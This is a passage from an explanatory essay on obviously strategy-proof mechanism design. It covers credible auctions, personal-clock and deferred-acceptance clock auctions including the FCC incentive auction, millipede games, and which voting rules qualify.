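The slides for Zhang and Levin also describe intermediate cases, in which people sort the possible states into groups and compare the range of payoffs within each group. In one example with four states, act U pays 20, 11, 5 and 8, and act D pays 25, 22, 10 and 20. Over all four states, D is not obviously better, because its lowest payoff is 10 and U's highest is 20. But someone who separates the first two states from the last two sees that D pays at least 22 and U at most 20 in the first group, and that D pays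 at least 10 and U at most 8 in the second. The axioms become those of expected utility when every state is its own group, and those of obvious preference when all states are in one group.

The player is implausibly capable in another respect, because she knows every outcome that a plan could lead to, however long the plan is. Li's survey gives the example of a chess position from which White can force a win. The winning strategy is obviously dominant from there on, because its worst outcome is a win and no outcome is better. Yet strong players often miss such strategies in positions that computers have solved. The theorem is about checking a proposed strategy, and Li lists finding the strategy in a deep game tree among the difficulties that the criterion leaves out.

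### Promises a player can check

A participant who can't work out for herself that honesty is best might take the designer's word for it, but Li's survey gives two reasons to be careful. First, the designer may be mistaken. The National Resident Matching Program once told medical students that its algorithm made it best to rank programs truthfully, when at that time it didn't. Google made a similar claim about its advertising auctions, citing Nobel Prize-winning economics, and was also wrong. As far as Li knows, both were honest mistakes. Second, even if the rules make honesty best, the designer may not follow them.

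Li's other theorem deals with this second worry. A planner talks to the players privately, one at a time. At each step, the planner sends a player a query with a list of acceptable replies, and the player picks one. The planner then either sends another query, to the same player or a different one, or announces an outcome and ends the game. By the end, each player has seen only her own queries and replies and the outcome.

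Mechanism designers usually assume that the planner can commit to every detail of the procedure. Here, the planner can only make promises to a player that the player could catch it breaking. Formally, the planner promises each player that it will use a strategy from a certain set. For any strategy outside that set, there must be some way the players could act that would let this player observe something no strategy in the set could have produced. Li calls such a promise a bilateral commitment. A player sees the order of her own messages but not when the others get theirs, so the planner can't promise to approach people in a particular order.

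Bilateral commitments support a choice rule if two conditions hold. First, the planner's actual strategy keeps all the promises and, together with the players' strategies, produces the outcomes in the rule. Second, each player's strategy is a best response to anything the other players might do and anything the planner might do without breaking his promise to her. If the planner didn't have to keep his promises, he could promise everyone a fixed outcome, collect honest answers from people who thought their answers made no difference, and then choose any outcome he liked.

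According to the theorem about trust, a choice rule can be supported by bilateral commitments if and only if it is OSP-implementable. This follows from the theorem about understanding. Any procedure that sends queries and ends with an outcome is itself a game. You observe your own experience of that game and its outcome, which is exactly the information that indistinguishable games share. So if the planner wants to run *G*, the most he can promise you is to run *G* or some game that you can't distinguish from it. Your strategy is a best response to everything this promise allows only if it is weakly dominant in all of those games, which means it is obviously dominant in *G*.

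Suppose a seller promises to hold a second-price auction and takes bids by private message. You bid $100, the next-highest bid is $60, and the seller charges you $99. You would have seen the same thing in an honest auction with a rival bid of $99. At most, the seller can credibly promise that you will pay no more than your bid if you win. A seller who charged every winner her full bid would keep that promise, and against such a seller you should bid less than your value. Truthful bidding is therefore not a best response to everything the seller could do undetected.

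If the seller instead quotes you a rising price by phone, she can still invent rivals, and you may pay more. But the invented rivals give you no reason to play differently, because quitting early is still no better than staying until the price reaches your value.

A bidder who reasons perfectly but doesn't trust the seller has as much reason to want an OSP mechanism as a trusting bidder who can't reason case by case. The theorem about trust therefore doesn't support the word "obvious", but it gives a reason to use the criterion even if Li's limited player is a poor model of real people. A safeguard against cheating doesn't necessarily help bidders understand the auction. If everybody opens the sealed bids together in public, the seller can't invent one, but the auction is no easier to understand. Subjects in the 1987 experiment by Kagel, Harstad and Levin saw all the bids after each round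 and still overbid. Fear of a dishonest seller would in any case push bids down, so distrust can't explain the overbidding in these experiments.

### Would the seller want to cheat?

Li's planner has no aims of his own, so the theorem about trust doesn't cover whether he would want to break the rules. In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) assume the auctioneer wants revenue and ask which auctions she would run honestly. They mention a man in Connecticut who ran second-price auctions and admitted charging an elderly customer his full mail bid on every lot, even when it was well above the second-highest bid.

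In their model, the auctioneer promises to follow certain rules and communicates with each bidder in private. Each bidder sees their own messages with the auctioneer, whether they win, and what they pay. A deviation from the rules is safe if what each bidder sees always has an innocent explanation, meaning that some set of values for the other bidders would have produced the same observation under the promised rules. An auction is credible if no safe deviation brings the auctioneer more expected revenue than following the rules. The auctioneer can also deviate safely partway through the procedure. For example, a broker who earns a 10 percent commission for passing a seller's asking price to a buyer can quote the buyer a higher price and pocket the difference without either party noticing.

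The main results concern optimal auctions. An auction is optimal if it has the highest expected revenue among those that bidders are willing to join and in which the recommended strategies form an equilibrium. Akbarpour and Li assume that bidders draw their values independently from the same distribution, which satisfies a regularity condition, and that only the winner pays. The auctioneer sets a reserve price, below which she won't sell. They call an auction static if everyone bids once, without learning anything about the other bids. Their trilemma is that an optimal auction can have any two of three properties (static, strategy-proof and credible), but not all three. I have added the Dutch auction, in which the price falls until somebody claims the object, to the table.

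| Optimal auction | Static | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending clock | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dutch | No | No | Yes |

In a first-price auction the winner pays his own bid, so the auctioneer can't do better than selling to the highest bidder at that bid. But if the winner's payment in a static auction sometimes depends on the other bids, the auctioneer can exploit this. She sees all the bids before she names a price, so she can always charge the highest amount consistent with some set of rival bids. In a credible static auction, the winner's payment must therefore depend only on his own bid, which gives him a reason to bid below his value.

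The proof that the ascending auction is credible is less direct and relies on obvious dominance. Suppose the auctioneer had a profitable safe deviation. Each bidder's strategy is obviously dominant, so it would still be a best response if the auctioneer deviated. She could then announce the deviation as the rules of a new auction, and bidders would behave as before. The new auction would bring in more than the original. But the original was optimal, so no such deviation exists.

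Whether the seller gains from inventing bids depends on the reserve price. Suppose there are two bidders, whose values are equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100, and the object is worth nothing to the seller. The optimal reserve is $50, but the seller starts the clock at zero. Your rival quits at $20. If the seller stops there, she gets $20. If she invents a rival and lets the price run to $50, you will still be bidding with probability 5/8, so she expects $31.25. If your rival quits at $60 instead, running the price up to $70 brings an expected $52.50, less than the $60 she would get by stopping. She gains from inventing bids only when the price is below $50, so she has no reason to invent any if the clock starts at $50.

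An ascending auction with a reserve of zero is OSP but not credible, and a first-price auction is credible but not OSP, so neither property implies the other. Bilateral commitments concern the bidders' incentives. A bidder's strategy must remain best whatever the seller does undetected, regardless of the seller's aims or the distribution of values. Credibility concerns the seller's incentives, so it depends on the seller's aims and the distribution of values, and it applies to auctions without dominant strategies.

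The trilemma also depends on private communication. If all the bidders shared their bids after a second-price auction, the seller couldn't overstate the second-highest bid. But if even one bidder keeps his bid private, she can misreport it. Auctioneers can also use cryptography to prove that they followed the rules without revealing the bids, though Akbarpour and Li point out that this requires expensive infrastructure and persuading bidders that it works. Repeated sales may help in online advertising, where buyers can look for suspicious patterns, but this helps much less when a government sells a state-owned company once.

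The case for the first-price auction weakens if the seller has private information about her own cost. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that even the optimal first-price auction is then not credible, and the Dutch auction may fail as well. No static mechanism can implement the optimal outcome, but an ascending auction can.

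## Which auctions qualify, and how is that tested?

So far, the ascending clock auction is the only auction found to be obviously strategy-proof (OSP). Finding others is harder than finding strategy-proof auctions, because the revelation principle doesn't hold for obvious strategy-proofness. Any game tree that produces a choice rule could be an OSP mechanism for it, and the number of trees grows exponentially with the number of types. Theorists have therefore looked for a smaller family of trees that must contain an OSP mechanism if one exists.

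### Narrowing the search

Li's pruning principle removes the histories that no combination of types would reach. If nobody's value can exceed $100 but the clock in an ascending auction could run to $150, pruning stops the clock at $100. In a pruned mechanism, every available action is taken by at least one type, so the designer can label each action with the set of types that take it. Choosing an action amounts to announcing that your type is in that set.

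The designer can also show each player everything that has happened before her move. This splits the inequality for obvious dominance into a separate inequality for each history. Each covers fewer possibilities, so they all hold if the original did.

Truthful bidding is no longer weakly dominant in a second-price auction if the bidders announce their bids aloud, one after another. Suppose you value a painting at $10 and speak first. Your rival may plan to bid $12 if you say $10, and nothing if you say $11. Bidding $10 would then earn you nothing, while bidding $11 would earn you $10, because you win and pay nothing.

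Mackenzie's round-table mechanisms, in which players take turns publicly narrowing down their types, combine these simplifications. Other economists had proved similar results for players who remember at least some of their past actions. *A revelation principle for obviously strategy-proof implementation* (Mackenzie, 2018), the working paper behind the 2020 article, drops this condition.

The difference matters when a "player" is an organisation. An auctioneer could interview several employees of one firm without telling any of them what the others said. The theorem implies that she gains nothing by doing this, because she could implement the same rule by talking to one representative. If the choice rule involves chance, the designer may have to draw one round-table mechanism at random before play begins.

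### Which questions can the auctioneer ask?

A round-table mechanism is a series of questions about players' types. In *On the Computational Properties of Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, Golowich and Li (2022) call a question obvious if, for every type the player might still have, the worst outcome after an honest answer is at least as good as the best outcome after a dishonest one. The worst and best outcomes are taken over every combination of types that the other players might still have. A mechanism is OSP if all its questions are obvious.

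Suppose two bidders each have a value of $1, $2 or $3. The bidder with the higher value wins, ties go to bidder 1, and the winner pays the other bidder's value. The auctioneer can open by asking either bidder for their exact value or whether it is one particular number, which makes eight possible opening questions. For each question that fails, the table gives a value at which a bidder's best possible outcome from lying is better than their worst possible outcome from answering honestly.

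| Opening question | Put to bidder 1 | Put to bidder 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Is your value $1? | Fails at $2: honesty may earn $0, lying $1 | Passes |
| Is your value $2? | Fails at $2: honesty may earn $0, lying $1 | Fails at $2: honesty may earn $0, lying $1 |
| Is your value $3? | Fails at $3: honesty may earn $0, lying $2 | Fails at $3: honesty may earn $0, lying $2 |
| What is your value? | Fails at $2: honesty may earn $0, lying $1 | Fails at $2: honesty may earn $0, lying $1 |

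In the top left entry, bidder 1's value is $2, and the auctioneer asks him whether it is $1. If he truthfully says no, he may face a rival with a value of $3 and earn nothing. If he falsely says yes and his rival's value is $1, he wins the tie, pays $1 and earns $1.

Bidder 2 can't gain in this way because she loses ties. If she says that her value is $1, she can't win, so she earns nothing. If her value is actually $2 or $3, she never does worse than that by being honest. If her value is $1, lying can't help her, because she can't win at a price below $1.

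If bidder 2 says yes, bidder 1 wins and pays $1, whatever his value. If she says no, the auctioneer repeats the test, knowing that bidder 2's value is $2 or $3. She can now ask bidder 1 whether his value is $1. He can no longer win at a price of $1, so pretending to have that value would earn him nothing. The questions continue as follows:

1. Bidder 2, is your value $1? If yes, bidder 1 wins and pays $1.
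2. Bidder 1, is your value $1? If yes, bidder 2 wins and pays $1.
3. Bidder 2, is your value $2? If yes, bidder 1 wins and pays $2.
4. Bidder 1, is your value $2? If yes, bidder 2 wins and pays $2. If no, both values are $3, and bidder 1 wins the tie and pays $3.

Until the outcome is settled, exactly one question passes the test at each stage, so the auctioneer must ask it. The result is a rising clock auction. The price starts at $1, and the auctioneer asks bidder 2 and then bidder 1 whether they want to quit. If both stay, the price rises by $1 and the auctioneer asks again. When one quits, the other wins and pays the current price. Bidder 2 has to answer first because she loses ties.

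### Deciding by computer

Testing every question would take too long with many types, so Golowich and Li compare types two at a time. They link two types of a player if, for either type, the best outcome from imitating the other is better than the worst outcome from being honest. No obvious question can separate linked types, or types joined by a chain of links. At the start of the example, all three of bidder 1's values are linked, so the auctioneer can't ask him anything. For bidder 2, only $2 and $3 are linked, so the auctioneer can separate $1 from the other two.

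The algorithm looks for a player whose types fall into at least two unlinked groups, adds a question about which group her type is in, and repeats the process for each possible answer. If the questions eventually identify every player's type, the rule is OSP-implementable, and the questions form a mechanism that implements it. If the algorithm reaches a set of type combinations before then where no player's types can be split this way, no OSP mechanism exists for the rule.

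The algorithm never needs to go back and try another order, because an obvious question stays obvious when fewer types remain and there are fewer cases to compare. For the same reason, a single dead end shows that no obviously strategy-proof mechanism implements the rule. Any such mechanism would have to split the types in the dead end, and the first question to do so would also be obvious there. But the algorithm stopped because no obvious question was left.

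To state the running time, let |*T*ᵢ| be the number of types of player *i*. The input is a table with the payoff of every type of every player for every combination of reports, so its size is

|*c*| = (Σ|*T*ᵢ|) × (Π|*T*ᵢ|).

Checking whether the rule is strategy-proof takes time proportional to |*c*|. The algorithm for obvious strategy-proofness takes time at most proportional to |*c*| × Σ|*T*ᵢ|. In the example, Σ|*T*ᵢ| is 6 and Π|*T*ᵢ| is 9, so the table has 6 × 9 = 54 entries and the bound is proportional to 54 × 6 = 324. Building the mechanism also stays within this bound.

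With ten bidders and ten possible values, the table has a trillion entries. In a second-price auction, rivals' reports affect a bidder's payoff only through the number of rivals reporting each value. A table that uses this symmetry needs only about 49 million entries. Golowich and Li adapt their method to symmetric rules like this one, and for a fixed number of types its running time is polynomial in the number of players.

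A rule can be described even more briefly by a circuit of logic gates that computes the outcome from the reports. With this input, deciding whether the rule is strategy-proof and deciding whether it has an OSP mechanism are both co-NP-complete. Roughly, this means that a "no" answer always has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, but most computer scientists believe that no fast method can decide every case. One profitable lie is enough to prove that a rule is not strategy-proof. To prove that it has no OSP mechanism, it is enough to give a dead end, with enough links to connect all of each player's remaining types.

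### Personal clocks

The algorithm takes one rule at a time, but Li describes all the OSP mechanisms at once for a large family of problems, called binary allocation problems. In these problems, each player is either in or out, and the designer can also pay or charge her. A player with value *θ* who receives a transfer *t* (negative if she is charged) has payoff *θ* + *t* if she is in and *t* if she is out. In an auction where everybody wants one item, a bidder is "in" if she gets an item. When a government buys goods from suppliers, a supplier is "in" if she keeps her goods. When a town decides whether to build a bridge that everybody can use, either everybody is in or nobody is.

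An allocation rule can be made strategy-proof with suitable payments if and only if it is monotone, meaning that raising your value never moves you from in to out. If you are in, you pay the lowest value at which you would still have been in, given the others' types. The designer can change your payment only by adding or subtracting an amount that depends solely on the others' types.

Obvious strategy-proofness requires more. Suppose a question separates a value *a* from a higher value *b*. Suppose also that a player might end up in, with a transfer *x*, after giving *a*'s answer, and out, with a transfer *y*, after giving *b*'s answer.

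- A player with value *b* might get *y* by being honest and *b* + *x* by lying, so the question passes only if *y* ≥ *b* + *x*.
- A player with value *a* might get *a* + *x* by being honest and *y* by lying, so the question passes only if *a* + *x* ≥ *y*.

Together these give *a* ≥ *b*, which is false. A question can therefore separate two of a player's values only if the lower one is certain to lose or the higher one is certain to win. This means an auctioneer can't learn anything about a player's value without guaranteeing a win or a loss to some type of that player.

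Li calls the mechanisms that remain personal-clock auctions. Each player faces one of two kinds of clock from the first point where she has a real choice:

- **A clock on the price of being in.** If she is out, she gets a fixed amount, usually nothing. The price of being in can only rise. If she quits, she is out for certain.
- **A clock on the price of being out.** If she is in, she gets a fixed amount. The payment she would receive for being out can only fall. If she quits, she is in for certain.

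In an ordinary ascending auction, the clock shows the price each bidder would pay to get the item. A clock showing the payment for giving up the item suits a bidder who already owns it. Suppose bidder 1 in the example starts with the object and sells it at bidder 2's value if that is higher than his own. The auctioneer can open by asking him whether his value is $3. If it is, he keeps the object, which is worth as much to him as the highest payment he could have received. If it isn't, he either keeps the object or sells it for more than it is worth to him. The same bidder wins as before, but the new payments make it obvious that bidder 1 should answer this different opening question truthfully.

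According to Li's theorem, every OSP mechanism for a binary allocation problem is a personal-clock auction once the designer has pruned it, and every personal-clock auction is an OSP mechanism for some allocation rule. These auctions are also one-step simple, so players don't need to plan far ahead.

The designer still has plenty of freedom. Clocks can start at different prices and move at different speeds. Buyers can face a clock on the price of being in while sellers in the same market face one on the price of being out. Which clock a player gets and the price it shows can both depend on other players' earlier moves. The auctioneer can tell players as much or as little as she likes about the auction's progress, and she can remove a player who wanted to continue, as long as that player gets the fixed amount. A shop that offers its last chair to one customer after another at a set price is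 running a personal-clock auction in which each clock shows only one price.

The auctioneer must let a player quit at her first real choice and again whenever her price has moved against her. Suppose the price rises from $6 to $8 and a bidder who values the item at $7 can't leave. She could then lose $1 by staying in at $6 but would lose nothing by quitting, so the inequality fails at $6. If the price hasn't moved, the auctioneer doesn't have to offer the choice again.

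The auctioneer can offer several ways of quitting, for example by asking departing bidders for their exact values. A departing bidder's answer doesn't affect her own outcome, so she has no reason to lie, and the auctioneer can use it to set prices for those who remain. But a bidder who stays can have only one way of continuing if the price might still move against her.

The theorem implies that an auctioneer who wants an OSP mechanism has to use something like an ascending auction, and Li offers it as an answer to the question "Why are ascending auctions so common?" It is less clear whether the theorem explains the history, since auctioneers were using rising prices long before anybody had this criterion. The theorem also doesn't cover auctions in which one bidder can win several objects.

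### A rule that no clock can carry out

Some monotone rules have no personal-clock auction that implements them. *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation* (Milgrom and Segal, 2020) gives an example with three television stations in a line and only one channel available. Stations 1 and 3 are far enough apart to share it, but station 2 would interfere with both, so the government has to buy out either station 2 or the other two. To keep the most valuable broadcasting on the air, it should buy out station 2 if *v*₁ + *v*₃ is greater than *v*₂, where each *v* is a station's value to its owner, and otherwise buy out stations 1 and 3.

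This rule is monotone, because a station that becomes more valuable is more likely to stay on the air. Suppose that stations 1 and 3 are each worth between $10 million and $60 million to their owners, and station 2 between $30 million and $100 million. The government can open with an obvious question only if some value would guarantee a station's fate. No value does:

- Station 1 stays on the air even at $10 million if station 3 is worth $60 million and station 2 is worth $30 million. It goes off the air even at $60 million if station 3 is worth $10 million and station 2 is worth $100 million. The same holds for station 3 with the roles reversed.
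- Station 2 stays on the air even at $30 million if the others are worth $10 million each. It goes off the air even at $100 million if they are worth $60 million each.

Whatever payments the government chooses, it can't ask a first question, so the rule has no OSP mechanism.

The difficulty is that the stations are not substitutes under this rule. Economists say that a buyer treats sellers as substitutes if a seller it has chosen stays chosen when another seller becomes more expensive. Here, if station 3 becomes more valuable, the government may keep station 1 on the air as well instead of buying it, although nothing about station 1 has changed.

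### Buying back the airwaves

Milgrom and Segal studied clock auctions that do not try to find the best combination. In a deferred-acceptance clock auction, the buyer offers each seller a price and then lowers some of the prices in each round. A seller whose price has fallen can quit for good and keep its property. When prices stop falling, the remaining sellers sell at the last price they accepted. The buyer never restores a price it has lowered, and it accepts no seller until the end, as in the algorithm that assigns medical graduates to hospitals. In Li's terms, these are personal-clock auctions in which the falling price is paid for being "out", which here means selling, and sellers who are "in" keep their property and are paid nothing.

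For the three stations, the government could lower a base price *q*, offering *q* to stations 1 and 3 and 2*q* to station 2 because it blocks the other two. Suppose stations 1 and 3 are worth $20 million each and station 2 is worth $60 million. Station 2 quits when *q* falls to $30 million. The other two can't share its channel, so the government freezes their prices and buys them for $30 million each, a total of $60 million.

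The Vickrey auction, which extends the second-price auction, buys the same stations but pays each owner the highest value the owner could have claimed and still sold. Each gets $40 million, for a total of $80 million. Like the small firms that each wanted one licence, the two owners can gain by colluding. If both claim values of $10 million, they get $50 million each. The clock auction is OSP, so the owners can't both gain by colluding in it.

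The clock auction can choose the wrong stations. Suppose station 1 is worth $40 million, station 2 $60 million and station 3 $10 million. Station 1 quits first, at *q* = $40 million. The government then has to buy station 2 for $80 million, and it lowers station 3's price until that station quits too. Stations 1 and 3 stay on the air and are worth $50 million together, although station 2 alone is worth $60 million. The government also pays $10 million more than the $70 million it would pay in a Vickrey auction. Milgrom and Segal prove that a deferred-acceptance clock auction can maximise total value, or a similar objective, only if the resulting rule treats the sellers as substitutes.

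These auctions work by rejecting the least attractive offers one after another. Accepting the most attractive offers first doesn't work in the same way. An earlier draft of *Deferred-Acceptance Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation* (Milgrom and Segal, 2017) gives an example in which a seller has two objects, bidders 1 and 2 want one each, and bidder 3 wants both. The seller accepts the highest bid first and then any other bid that still fits. The highest value determines the outcome, but in an ascending clock auction the seller learns about the lowest values first, as the weakest bidders quit.

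Personal clocks on the price of being out would get around this. Every bidder would start with a right to be in, and the seller would offer each of them falling payments to give it up. The bidder with the highest value would be the first to refuse the payments, and would then be in for certain. Milgrom and Segal exclude these auctions by assuming that losers receive nothing. A seller who wants revenue would rarely choose one, because she would have to pay the losers.

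The Federal Communications Commission used a deferred-acceptance clock to buy back broadcasting rights in its incentive auction. It paid television stations about $10.1 billion and sold the freed spectrum to wireless companies for about $19.8 billion. Of 2,990 American and Canadian stations, 175 went off the air. The others had to fit into fewer channels under more than a million interference constraints.

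The Commission couldn't have run a Vickrey auction. Each payment depends on the difference between two maximum totals, one with the station and one without it, and computers could not find these maxima exactly in a reasonable time. With about 2,000 stations, a 1 percent error in one total would change a payment by 20 times the average station's value.

The clock auction required only a simpler check: whether a particular station could still fit on the air alongside those that had already quit. If software found a way to fit it in, the Commission could lower the station's price. If the software found that it couldn't, or ran out of time, the price stayed the same. The auction needed about 75,000 of these checks, and in simulations the software solved more than 99 percent of such checks within two seconds. A failed check might make the Commission overpay, but it didn't change an owner's best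 strategy, since the owner's price still could not rise.

The Commission offered each station a base price multiplied by the square root of the product of two numbers, one measuring how much the station would interfere with others and the other measuring the size of its broadcast area. Stations that were harder to fit in, like station 2 in the small example, therefore got higher offers.

The design also let the Commission stay within a budget. It couldn't spend more on stations than it raised from selling spectrum, after certain expenses. Whenever the cost was too high, it could aim to clear fewer channels and let prices fall further, which it did three times. A Vickrey auction would not be strategy-proof if the sale were cancelled whenever the cost was too high, because a winning station could raise its own bid to reduce another winner's payment and so make cancellation less likely.

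A station that sold also revealed only that it would accept the final price, not how much lower it would have gone. Milgrom and Segal prove that if a procedure protects winners' privacy in this way, and honesty is an equilibrium in it even when bidders know each other's values, then a deferred-acceptance clock auction can implement the same rule.

They and their collaborators compared the clock auction with the Vickrey auction by simulating a smaller problem, with 202 stations in and around New York. In five simulations, the stations that the clock auction took off the air were worth on average 5 percent more than the least valuable set the government could have bought, and at worst 10 percent more. The government paid between 14 and 30 percent less than in the Vickrey auction. The Vickrey auction took more than 90 days of computer time on average, while the clock auction took an hour and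 a half.

The simulations assumed that every station had a different owner and that all of them bid truthfully. Truthful bidding is obviously dominant only for an owner with one station to sell, and investors had bought several stations in some cities before the auction. In the second example above, suppose one company owns both station 1, worth $40 million to it, and station 2, worth $60 million. If the company bids truthfully, it keeps station 1 and sells station 2 for $80 million. If it withdraws station 1 when *q* is still $50 million, it sells station 2 for $100 million. Milgrom and Segal could not measure how much this happened in the real auction, because the bids are secret by law.

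## Which voting rules and other choices without money qualify?

A bidder in a clock auction can safely stay in because she can leave before the price passes her value. A designer who assigns rooms, picks a site for a library or divides up work often can't use prices, so something else has to make it safe for players to stay in. Pycia and Troyan worked out what that has to be.

### Clinching and passing

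Suppose you and a flatmate are moving into a flat with three rooms, A, B and C, and one of them will stay empty. You choose as follows:

1. You take A, take B, or wait. If you take a room, your flatmate chooses one of the other two.
2. If you wait, your flatmate chooses any of the three rooms.
3. If he takes C, you choose between A and B. If he takes A or B, you get C.

Clinching means taking a guaranteed outcome and leaving the game, and passing means staying in without a fixed outcome. If you like A or B best, you should clinch it at once. If you like C best, you should pass. The worst that can then happen is that your flatmate takes C and you get your favourite of A and B. That is also the best you could have clinched at the start, so passing satisfies the inequality for obvious dominance.

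Suppose instead that the last step automatically gives you B if he takes C, and that you rank the rooms C, A, B. Passing may leave you with B, although you could have clinched A, while clinching A gives up the chance of C. Neither choice is obviously dominant, so the new mechanism is not OSP.

Pycia and Troyan call a game a millipede game if players see all earlier moves and three conditions hold:

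- Chance moves at most once, at the very beginning.
- At each move, all of a player's actions except at most one are clinching actions, and a player who clinches never moves again. The remaining action, if there is one, is to pass.
- Suppose a player could have hoped for some outcome but never had the chance to clinch it, and it becomes impossible for her. At her next move, she must be able to clinch everything she could have clinched before. If the game ends before she moves again, there can have been only one such thing, and she must receive it.

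The name "millipede game" is a play on the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. The recommended strategy for a player in a millipede game is to clinch her favourite among the outcomes still possible for her if she can, and otherwise to pass. A serial dictatorship is a millipede game in which nobody ever passes. In other millipede games, a player who passes may have to wait many moves before she gets her old options back, so she needs a lot of foresight to see that passing is safe.

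Their theorem covers problems without transfers, where no outcome is better than another for every type of a player, as having more money would be. It also requires rich preferences, meaning that a player may have any strict ranking of the things she cares about, such as the rooms she might get. Under these conditions, every millipede game with the recommended strategies is OSP, and for every OSP mechanism there is a millipede game that gives the same outcomes for every combination of types.

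The argument about the flat shows why millipede games are OSP. The proof of the converse starts with any OSP mechanism, which stays OSP if the designer shows players all earlier moves and puts all the chance moves at the beginning.

Suppose a player has two passing actions, which each leave more than one result open to her. Pycia and Troyan show that after at least one of them, she can secure her favourite remaining result through her later choices. The designer can therefore let her clinch that result immediately. Repeating this step leaves at most one passing action at each move.

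The third condition follows from the same reasoning as in the altered flat. Suppose a player could once have clinched A but can no longer do so, and C has since become impossible. If she ranks C first and A second, she had no obviously dominant choice at the earlier move. The proof needs rich preferences here because that ranking has to be possible.

### Votes in which any ranking is possible

In a vote, everyone gets the same outcome, so a voter who clinches an outcome decides for everyone. This makes it hard to compensate someone who has passed. Suppose a town is choosing between a park, a library and a car park. The first voter can clinch the park, but she wants the library and passes. The next voter clinches the car park. The library is now impossible, so the third condition entitles the first voter to the park, but the town is already getting a car park.

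If only the park and the library are possible, compensation is automatic. A voter who gives up the chance to clinch the park, and then sees the library become impossible, gets the park. Pycia and Troyan conclude that when voters may have any strict ranking, every OSP mechanism is equivalent to one of the following:

- a dictatorship, in which the first voter to move picks any outcome the rules allow;
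- a chain of voters deciding between two outcomes, in which each voter can either clinch one of them or pass to the next voter, until somebody can clinch either.

For example, five committee members might decide on a grant in turn. The first and third can approve it or pass, the second and fourth can reject it or pass, and the fifth decides if the first four pass. If the second or fourth member wants the grant approved, passing is the better choice, because the worst that can happen is that the grant is rejected anyway.

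Bade and Gonczarowski (2016), in *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness*, call these chains proto-dictatorships. They show that a mechanism with two possible outcomes is OSP only if it has this form. One example is a rule that lets each member in turn veto it or pass, so that the grant needs everyone's approval.

A rule with two outcomes is OSP-implementable if a first voter can force one of the outcomes alone, a second can do so if the first passes, and so on until the outcome is settled. *On Obvious Strategy-proofness and Single-peakedness* (Arribillaga, Massó and Neme, 2019) gives an example that fails at the first step. In terms of the grant, approval requires support from members 1 and 2, members 1 and 3, or members 4 and 5. No member can approve the grant alone, and none can block it alone, because at least one of the pairs doesn't include her.

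The result about dictators resembles the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s. According to that theorem, if at least three outcomes can occur and voters may have any ranking, every strategy-proof rule is a dictatorship. Every OSP mechanism is strategy-proof, so the theorem applies to OSP mechanisms too. A dictatorship is also OSP, because the dictator simply picks what she wants, so requiring obvious strategy-proofness excludes no further rules in this case. The theorem doesn't restrict votes between two outcomes, and there the stronger requirement excludes many strategy-proof rules.

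### Majority voting

Suppose Ann, Bea and Cal choose between the park and the library by majority vote. Voting for their favourite is weakly dominant for each of them, since a person's vote matters only if the other two disagree, and then it decides the outcome.

Majority voting is nevertheless not OSP, however the designer arranges the moves. Some voter must be the first whose action depends on her preference. Call her Ann, and suppose she prefers the park. There are only two possible preferences, so her action reveals which one she has. If she is honest, the library can still win, because Bea and Cal may both want it. If she pretends to prefer the library, the park can still win for the same reason. Her best outcome from lying is better than her worst outcome from honesty, so the inequality fails. Changing the order or telling voters more doesn't help, because nobody has revealed anything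 before Ann's move.

If the three vote aloud in turn, only the first voter has this problem. Once Ann has voted for the park, Bea can make the park win by voting for it too. If Bea prefers the library, she can safely vote for the library, because the worst result is the park, which she would have got by voting for the park. Cal either decides the outcome or can't affect it.

The same argument works for any number of voters if approval needs more than one vote but fewer than all of them, because the first voter can't settle the outcome. Among rules that choose between two options and treat all voters alike, only two qualify, approval by a single vote and approval by unanimity. A jury of twelve therefore qualifies if it needs all twelve votes, but not if it needs eleven. *Obvious Strategy-proofness with Respect to a Partition* (Arribillaga, Massó and Neme, 2024) proposes that each voter take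 the plans of certain fellow voters as given, which can change which rules qualify.

Majority voting between two options is not OSP, but this is weak evidence that voters would misreport. Li's theorem about understanding shows how confused they would have to be. A voter who knows only that either option may win after either vote can't tell majority voting from a game in which the option with fewer votes wins, where she should vote against her favourite. Real voters know that voting for an option helps it. The theorem about trust is more relevant. If an official counts the ballots in private, a voter on the losing side can't check the count. Counting them in public solves this problem, although the vote is still not OSP.

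### Options on a line

Voters' rankings are often less varied. Suppose coworkers are choosing an office temperature. Each person has an ideal temperature and likes others less the further they are from it in either direction. She may still prefer two degrees too warm to one degree too cold, since the condition only compares options on the same side of her ideal. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. People may also have single-peaked preferences about the size of a budget or the location of a bus stop on a street.

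When preferences are single-peaked, a strategy-proof rule need not be a dictatorship. The best-known example picks the median ideal point. If three people share an office and their ideal temperatures are 18, 21 and 22 degrees, the rule picks 21. The person who wants 18 could change the result only by claiming to want more than 21, which would make the office warmer.

Median voting is not OSP with three or more voters, for the same reason as majority voting. The first voter to reveal anything could end up with a temperature she dislikes if she is honest and the others agree on it, or with her ideal temperature if she lies and the others all share that ideal.

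The rule that picks the lowest ideal point does have an OSP mechanism, which works like an ascending clock auction. The thermostat starts at the lowest possible temperature and goes up one degree at a time, and anyone can stop it at any step. Your best strategy is to let it rise until it reaches your ideal and then stop it. If it is at 18 and your ideal is 21, the worst that can happen if you let it rise is that somebody else stops it before 21, which is no worse for you than stopping it at 18. Starting at the highest temperature and going down picks the highest ideal point in the same way.

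The rising thermostat is not a millipede game. Suppose your ideal temperature is 21, you pass up the chance to stop the thermostat at 18, and someone else stops it at 19. You can no longer have either 21 or 18. Someone who ranks 21 first and prefers 18 to 19 would be worse off for having waited, but single-peaked preferences rule out that ranking.

Bade and Gonczarowski describe the OSP rules when the options are all the whole numbers and the rule is unanimous, meaning it picks any option that is everyone's ideal. They call these rules dictatorships with safeguards against extremism. One person, the dictator, chooses freely from a central range, and others can limit her if she wants an option outside that range.

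Suppose Ann is the dictator and can choose any temperature from 19 to 21. Bea can stop a rise at any temperature from 21 up, and Cal at any temperature from 23 up. If Ann wants 25, she asks for the temperature to rise. If Bea's ideal is 22, she stops it there. If Bea's ideal is 26, she doesn't stop it, and Cal, whose ideal is 20, stops it at 23, the earliest the rules let him. Asking for a rise is safe for Ann because the result can't be below 21, the warmest temperature she could have chosen herself.

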